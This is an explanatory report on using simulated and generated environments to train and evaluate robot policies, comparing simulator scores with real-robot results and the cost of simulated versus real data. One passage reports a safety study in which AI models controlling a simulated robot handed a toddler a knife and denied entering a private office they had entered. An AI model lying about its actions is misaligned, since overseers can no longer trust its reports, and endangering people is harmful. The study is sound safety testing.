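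The simulation company Lightwheel has used World Labs' Marble to make test environments. Marble generates a room from a 360-degree photograph or a few ordinary ones, and Lightwheel adds its own objects and tasks in Isaac Sim. World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025) says this cuts the time to create an environment from weeks to minutes. It includes no comparison with real robots, so it does not show that scores in these environments predict real-world performance.

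| Test | Who reports the result | Policies compared | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimFoundry | Researchers at NVIDIA and four universities who built it | 3 to 5 per task | r = 0.911 |
| RoboWorld | Its developers | 8 | r = 0.989 |
| Runway's video model | The vendor | 8 | r = 0.95 |
| Genesis World 1.0 | The vendor, through the trade press | Not stated | "89 percent" |
| Lightwheel with Marble | The vendors | Not stated | Not stated |

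A simulator's developers have an interest in it scoring well, even if they aren't selling it. SIMPLER and PolaRiS both did much worse when other teams tested them than in their developers' own studies, although the other teams also used different policies, tasks and procedures.

### When a good correlation misleads

With few policies, a high correlation can arise by chance. If the real and simulated scores of three policies were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would still reach 0.91 about 14% of the time. With five policies, it would reach 0.91 less than 2% of the time. Even with eight policies, Runway's correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.74 to 0.99. SimFoundry's seven correlations were all above 0.8, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

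Researchers sometimes compensate for small samples by combining tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 pairs of methods and tasks because four methods per task gave unstable rankings. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for generated scenes by combining three tasks, four policies and several levels of difficulty. Combining tasks makes the correlation more stable but changes what it measures. A simulator that only reproduces which tasks are hard and which are easy can get a high combined correlation without distinguishing between policies on any one task.

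A wide spread of skill has a similar effect. Suppose four policies have real scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.80 and 0.85, and simulated scores of 0.15, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.80. The correlation is 0.99, yet the simulator ranks the two weak policies in the wrong order, and the two strong ones as well. The hard choice for a developer is usually between two good policies, and here the simulator scores the worse one higher. In Runway's study, the human ratings correctly identified the best and worst policies but misordered some of the six in between.

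The clearest failures involve policies tested in the same simulator they trained in. SimFoundry's figure of 0.911 came from policies that had not trained in its scenes. Ranawaka and colleagues also tested versions of π0.5 that had trained there, and the results for storing a marker in a drawer look very different.

| Demonstrations used to train π0.5 | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
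|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60% | 20% |
| Real | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 92% |

A developer relying on the simulator would have chosen the policy trained on simulated data over the one trained on real data, although the policy trained on real data succeeded three times as often in reality. The simulator also gave the worst and best policies the same score. On a two-armed robot, four policies trained with different numbers of object variants all scored 97% or 98% at throwing away trash in simulation, but their real success rates were 0%, 9%, 45% and 28%. When every policy does well in simulation, as in Habitat before the retuning, the scores don't show which policies are better.

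A little practice in the simulator can still make a test more accurate, because it helps a policy cope with unfamiliar images and controls. In *A Practical Recipe*, limited training in REALM raised the average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall match with reality. With 20, the pattern of which types of change caused the most failures matched reality less closely than with no practice.

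### Driving, humanoids and safety tests

Li and colleagues note that developers commonly test self-driving cars in simulation before putting them on the road. The Waymo World Model (2026), which Waymo built on Genie 3, generates worlds for this kind of testing. Engineers can't safely stage many of the rare events a car has to handle, but they can include them in a generated street.

For driving, however, a simulator sometimes needs to predict how often a car will crash as well as rank software versions by safety. A correct ranking is enough for a company choosing between two versions, but the company also needs the crash rate to decide whether to release a car. A simulator that ranked every version correctly but showed only a tenth of the real crashes could lead the company to release an unsafe car.

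Some recent tests have no real-world scores for comparison. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The firm reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

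Astra's lead is larger than chance would normally produce, but the gap between the other two models is not. The navigation and laundry tasks did not separate the models, because every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The published results don't include the same tasks on a physical G1, so they don't show whether Astra would also lead on a real robot.

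Simulation also lets researchers test behaviour that would be dangerous to try on real people. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first using written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In the written versions, the models nearly always behaved safely and honestly. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

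Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a home. But the contrast with the written versions shows that a model can pass a safety test in words and fail when it has to recognise the same situation through a robot's camera.

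## Simulated experience compared with real robot data and human video

Developers could spend the same money on generating simulated kitchens or on recording robots or people in real ones. The value of a generated kitchen therefore depends on how much those recordings cost and how much a robot learns from them. Developers can also train a policy on simulated and real demonstrations together, which is called co-training.

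### Levine's objection to substitutes

Sergey Levine argued for real robot data in the 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". Levine is a professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which trains its models on such data, so the argument is also in the company's interest. Levine uses "spork", a utensil that works poorly as both a spoon and a fork, as a name for cheap substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, videos of people and recordings made with handheld grippers.

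Levine argues that substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation and human video, help only where they overlap with reality. A robot can learn from a simulated drawer where to grip and which way to pull, but not how hard to pull if the simulated friction is wrong. What it learns transfers most easily when its policy doesn't distinguish the simulated drawer from the real one. More capable models detect more of the differences, so in his view substitutes become less useful as models improve. Developers can hide the differences from a model, but only by limiting its ability to make distinctions, which is what makes a large model worth training. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement real data but not replace it.

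On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked why robots can't learn from simulators as pilots do. Levine replied that pilots use the simulator knowing they will have to fly a real aircraft. A model trained on several kinds of data just learns to do well on each, like someone who plays a flying game to win. Levine added that experience a system creates for itself is good for rehearsal but "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world". A scene generator may contain information about kitchens that a robot policy lacks. But if its training data contained nothing about how stiff drawers are, generating more kitchens won't add that information.

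Levine remarked that, of the readers who found the essay obvious, about half thought it was obviously right and half thought it was obviously wrong. One reader suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to detect the simulators' faults. Another said that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills and asked how much real data a robot needs, which experiments can begin to answer.

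### Coverage, rare cases and cost

Supporters of simulation reply that real data is accurate but narrow. Fifty demonstrations on one kitchen counter show objects in only a few places, and a robot might work for months before it encounters a situation that makes it fail. A simulator can place objects anywhere, or start the arm in an awkward position, with almost no extra effort.

Building the simulator takes much of the effort in simulated training, and AI is starting to reduce it. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Ken Goldberg's group gave a general-purpose AI model a physics engine and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. The model built a simulation, and coding agents used it to improve the robot's program before running it on the real robot. In one trial, the robot knocked the bar over because the video didn't reveal its mass. The example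 favors simulation because the simulator took little effort to build, but it also shows the need for real robot data, since only contact with the real bar could reveal its mass.

### What co-training added in 2025

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, carried out the study behind the often-quoted average gain of 38%. They trained policies by imitation, minimising this error:

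L = α·L_sim + (1 − α)·L_real

L_sim and L_real are the policy's errors on simulated and real demonstrations, and α is the share of training examples that come from simulation. The team collected 20 or 50 real demonstrations per task. It then built rough simulated versions of the tasks, with the same goals and object types but without copying them exactly, and used software to turn a few dozen human demonstrations into thousands. It also added existing simulated demonstrations that were not designed for these real tasks, 60,000 for the arm and 10,000 for the humanoid.

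| Task | Robot | Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations made for the task | Success with real data only | Success with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter to sink | Panda arm | 50 | 10,000 | 44% | 72% |
| Counter to cabinet | Panda arm | 50 | 10,000 | 38% | 72% |
| Closing a cabinet door | Panda arm | 50 | 10,000 | 10% | 100% |
| Moving a cup | GR-1 humanoid | 20 | 1,000 | 65% | 85% |
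| Putting milk on a shelf | GR-1 humanoid | 20 | 1,000 | 50% | 80% |
| Pouring a ball into a bowl | GR-1 humanoid | 20 | 1,000 | 65% | 90% |
| Average | | | | 45.3% | 83.2% |

The 38% gain is in percentage points, and much of it comes from the cabinet door task. The other five tasks still improved by about 27 points on average.

The best value of α in the cup task was 99%, so real demonstrations supplied only 1% of the training samples. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 20 real ones, training used each simulated demonstration about twice as often as each real one. An even split was worse, but the few real demonstrations were essential, since raising α to 99.9% cut success from 95% to 60%.

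The results also support the argument that simulated data can cover conditions missing from the real data. Maddukuri and colleagues removed the real demonstrations in which the object lay in the middle of the work area, then tested the policies with the object there. Adding simulated data to the remaining real data raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100% and the arm's from 11% to 28%. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones raised success from 52% to 86%, with the largest gains in conditions the real data didn't cover.

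### How the gain changes as real data grows

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, varied the amount of real data for one task, pushing a T-shaped block to a target. With 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated data raised the number of successes in 20 attempts from 2 to 14. With 50, it raised the number from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded in all 20 attempts without simulated data, so adding it could not raise the score.

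These are the best results from several mixtures, each tested only 20 times, so they probably overstate the benefit of co-training a little. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat real data alone. The same pushing study found that the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too, in larger tests that used a second simulator in place of the real world.

Wei and colleagues also tested something close to Levine's central claim. They found that the best policies learned to tell simulation from reality, which helped because simulated and real physics call for different actions. When the simulated images matched real ones perfectly, the policies did worse because they could no longer tell which physics applied. Labelling each example with its source improved their performance. Levine was right that good learners notice the difference and that hiding it does harm.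 But the policies still learned from the simulated data after noticing, so a substitute can be useful even when the learner recognizes it.

In other studies, simulated data still helped after the amount of real data grew tenfold. Maddukuri and colleagues kept 4,000 simulated demonstrations and increased the real ones from 40 to 400, and co-training still outperformed training on real data alone. (NVIDIA's research digest, *R²D²*, attributes the 38% gain to this experiment, but it comes from the tasks with 20 or 50 demonstrations.) *SimScale* (2025), a study of driving, found that the benefit hardly narrowed as real data grew from 10,000 scenes to 100,000, but the simulated data grew in proportion because the developers derived it from the real scenes. Simulation may keep its value if each new real recording is also used to generate new simulated ones.

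More capable policies are a harder test. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two VLAs on four tasks, with 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones for each task.

| Average real success | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Simulated demonstrations added | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation added | 64.0% | 66.1% |

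The stronger model, π0.5, gained 19 points from the simulated demonstrations, compared with 31 for OpenVLA. The demonstrations made no clear difference on picking and placing, where π0.5 already succeeded in 71.9% of attempts. This pattern fits Levine's argument, but two models are too few to establish a trend. When the team removed real data from both stages of training, π0.5 succeeded at picking and placing in only 6.3% of attempts.

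Adding simulated data doesn't help every policy. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), one policy's success rate on a difficult task rose from 30% to 50% when the ratio of simulated to real data increased from 1:1 to 5:1, but another type of policy never succeeded at that task with any mixture. In *Zero-HLM*, humanoid policies trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations did worse than one trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The simulation-only policy appears to have used a better set of simulated data, so this result doesn't show that the real demonstrations hurt performance.

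### Genie Sim 3.0

Co-training studies measure what simulated data adds to real data, whereas *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The paper's platform, from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, is unrelated to Google's Genie. It uses a language model to assemble scenes from a library of 5,140 objects, and the team used it to produce more than 10,000 hours of simulated robot data covering 200 tasks.

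The team fine-tuned π0.5 on either real or simulated recordings of four tasks, then ran each version 50 times on a real AgiBot G1 robot. The table gives task scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Selecting by colour | Recognising size | Grasping targets | Organising items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 real episodes | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 500 real episodes | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
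| 500 simulated episodes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 1,500 simulated episodes | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

In this experiment, about two simulated episodes were as useful as one real one. Five hundred simulated episodes were slightly more useful than 200 real ones. Interpolating between the two simulated results suggests that 830 to 960 simulated episodes would have matched 500 real ones, depending on the curve used.

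Yin and colleagues say that synthetic data can replace real data "under controlled conditions". In their experiment, every policy ran on the same model of robot, in layouts that the team had also set up in the simulator. Every policy also started from π0.5, which had already learned from a large amount of real robot data, so the result applies only to the last stage of training. The team did not test more than 500 real episodes.

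Across eight tasks, policies trained on simulated data averaged 0.83 and those trained on real data averaged 0.75. The difference comes entirely from the four tasks in the table, where the simulated policies had three times as many episodes. On the other four, which included placing a block in a drawer, the averages were 0.88 for simulated data and 0.89 for real data.

### Recordings of people

The largest collections of real data now come from people rather than robots. Generalist AI's GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of recordings of people wearing low-cost devices during ordinary activities. These recordings don't directly close Goldberg's data gap, which concerned robot data. GEN-1 needs robot data only at the end of training, about one hour for each task.

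Generalist reports that GEN-1 averages 99% success on a set of tasks that includes folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GEN-0, and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without the human recordings. The difference between the two GEN-0 versions is better evidence of the recordings' effect, because GEN-1 also had better algorithms and was trained with reinforcement learning. The company says its results required no large simulation dataset.

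This success fits poorly with a strict reading of Levine's essay, because recordings from wearable devices and handheld grippers are substitutes too. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which Levine co-wrote with Kareer, Pertsch and others, also gives evidence against that reading. They trained VLAs on increasingly varied robot data and then added recordings of people. The human recordings began to help only after the robot data had become varied enough, so a better-trained model got more out of a substitute rather than less.

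Levine's remarks on the podcast fit this result better than the essay does. He said that a model must first become very good at using real data, and can then use other sources, including simulation. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, gives an example. The model was pretrained without simulated data, yet after being shown one demonstration recorded in a simulator, it could carry out the task on a real robot without further training. The company reports 59% average success after a single demonstration of any kind, but no separate figure for simulated ones.

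Opinion has moved towards human data. The roboticist Eric Jang used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of data from remotely operated robots, but now thinks a model can learn broadly from another source, such as handheld grippers or first-person video, and then needs only a little robot data to learn control. Joel Jang's *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026) goes further and calls human experience the only scalable path, though this is a personal view, not that of Joel Jang's employer, NVIDIA.

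Karcini and colleagues point out that ordinary video lacks the robot commands a policy must learn. It also does not record the forces that concerned Brooks. Wearable devices can record hand movements, but a developer still has to adapt those movements to a robot's gripper and arm.

### NVIDIA's DreamGen

DreamGen produces new robot recordings with a video generator instead of a physics engine. According to NVIDIA, developers adapt the generator to their robot using a small set of real demonstrations. They then give it an image and an instruction, and it produces a video of the robot doing the task. A second model infers the robot's actions from the changes between frames, and the policy learns from the video and the inferred actions.

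The generator has learned from millions of hours of real-world data, so the method can supply knowledge missing from the robot's few demonstrations. However, the video may show the wrong physics, and the second model may infer the wrong action. NVIDIA reports that robot policies improve when the video generator follows instructions and physics more accurately.

NVIDIA says it used this method to develop its humanoid model GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, and that collecting the data by hand would have taken nearly three months. That is roughly 60 times faster in elapsed time. NVIDIA doesn't say how much computing the 36 hours took, or how many people would have worked for the three months, so the comparison doesn't show which method costs less.

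### What developers train on

Some leading developers use simulated data and others do without it.

| Developer and model | Training data, according to the developer or to Karcini and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Generalist AI, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 | Recordings of people, plus a little data for each task; no simulated data in GEN-1.5's pretraining |
| NVIDIA, GR00T N1 | First-person human video, real and simulated robot recordings, other synthetic data |
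| NVIDIA, GR00T N1.5 | Real and simulated data, plus DreamGen's videos |
| Skild AI, Skild Brain | Simulation, videos of people, feedback from real robots |

NVIDIA sells simulation software and Generalist builds its own recording devices, so each has invested in the kind of data it recommends. None of these developers has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without simulated data. Their work shows that both approaches can produce working robots, but not how much the simulated data contributes.

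Simulated training data may also help with evaluation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes teams that add a small amount of simulated data to a large real dataset so that tests in simulation better reflect real performance.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer needs the equivalent of N real demonstrations of one task. Recording them costs N·c_r, where c_r is the cost of each. Simulating them costs F + m·N·c_s, where F is the cost of setting up the simulation, c_s is the cost of each simulated demonstration, and m is the number of simulated demonstrations that match one real one. The two methods cost the same when:

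N = F / (c_r − m·c_s)

If an operator, a robot and a workspace together cost $60 an hour, and each demonstration takes a minute including the reset, then c_r is $1. Ai2's estimate for MolmoBot's data works out at 0.6 to 1.7 cents per demonstration, so 2 cents is a cautious figure for c_s. Genie Sim 3.0 suggests that m is about 2. Setting up a simulation by hand might take an engineer a week, which would make F about $3,000. If a generator does most of the work and a person spends half a day checking the result, F might be $300. The hourly rates and set-up times are guesses.

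| Simulated demonstrations that match one real one (m) | Break-even with $3,000 set-up | Break-even with $300 set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,125 real demonstrations | 313 |
| 10 | 3,750 | 375 |
| 40 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| 50 or more | Never | Never |

Within a wide range, the break-even point depends less on the quality of the simulated data than on F, the cost of setting up the simulation. If the data is five times less useful (m = 10 instead of 2), the break-even point rises by a fifth, while cutting F by 90% lowers it by 90%. Automatic generation mainly reduces F, which is the strongest economic argument for generated worlds.

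Even so, a single easy task may not justify the cost of a simulation. In the block-pushing study, 50 real demonstrations plus simulated data did about as well as 150 real ones. At $1 per demonstration, that saves $100, which is less than even the cheaper set-up costs. The simulation would pay for itself only if the developer reused it for other tasks, robots or tests.

Simulation compares better with real data when a robot needs experience in many places. If sending a robot and an operator to unfamiliar homes raises the cost of each real demonstration to $5, a $300 simulation breaks even at about 60 demonstrations. But m isn't constant. Once extra simulated data stops helping, as it did for Wei and colleagues, no amount of it can match another real demonstration.

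Simulation has a harder time competing on cost with recordings of people. Generalist describes a set of about 50 short demonstrations that lasts five minutes in total. At $30 an hour, each would cost about 5 cents. If one were worth as much as a robot demonstration, a $300 simulation with m at 2 would break even only after 30,000 demonstrations. If it took four human demonstrations to match one from a robot, the break-even point would fall to 1,875. Whether simulation saves money therefore depends heavily on how well human recordings transfer to robots, which developers have only begun to measure.

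The calculation also treats a simulator only as a source of demonstrations. A policy can also practise in a simulator by trial and error, which recordings of people or robots don't allow because they can't respond when it tries something different. In Shi and colleagues' drawer task, π0.5 never opened the drawer when trained on real demonstrations alone. Adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations raised its success rate to 10%, and letting it practise in the simulator raised it to 65%, although each figure rests on only 20 real attempts.
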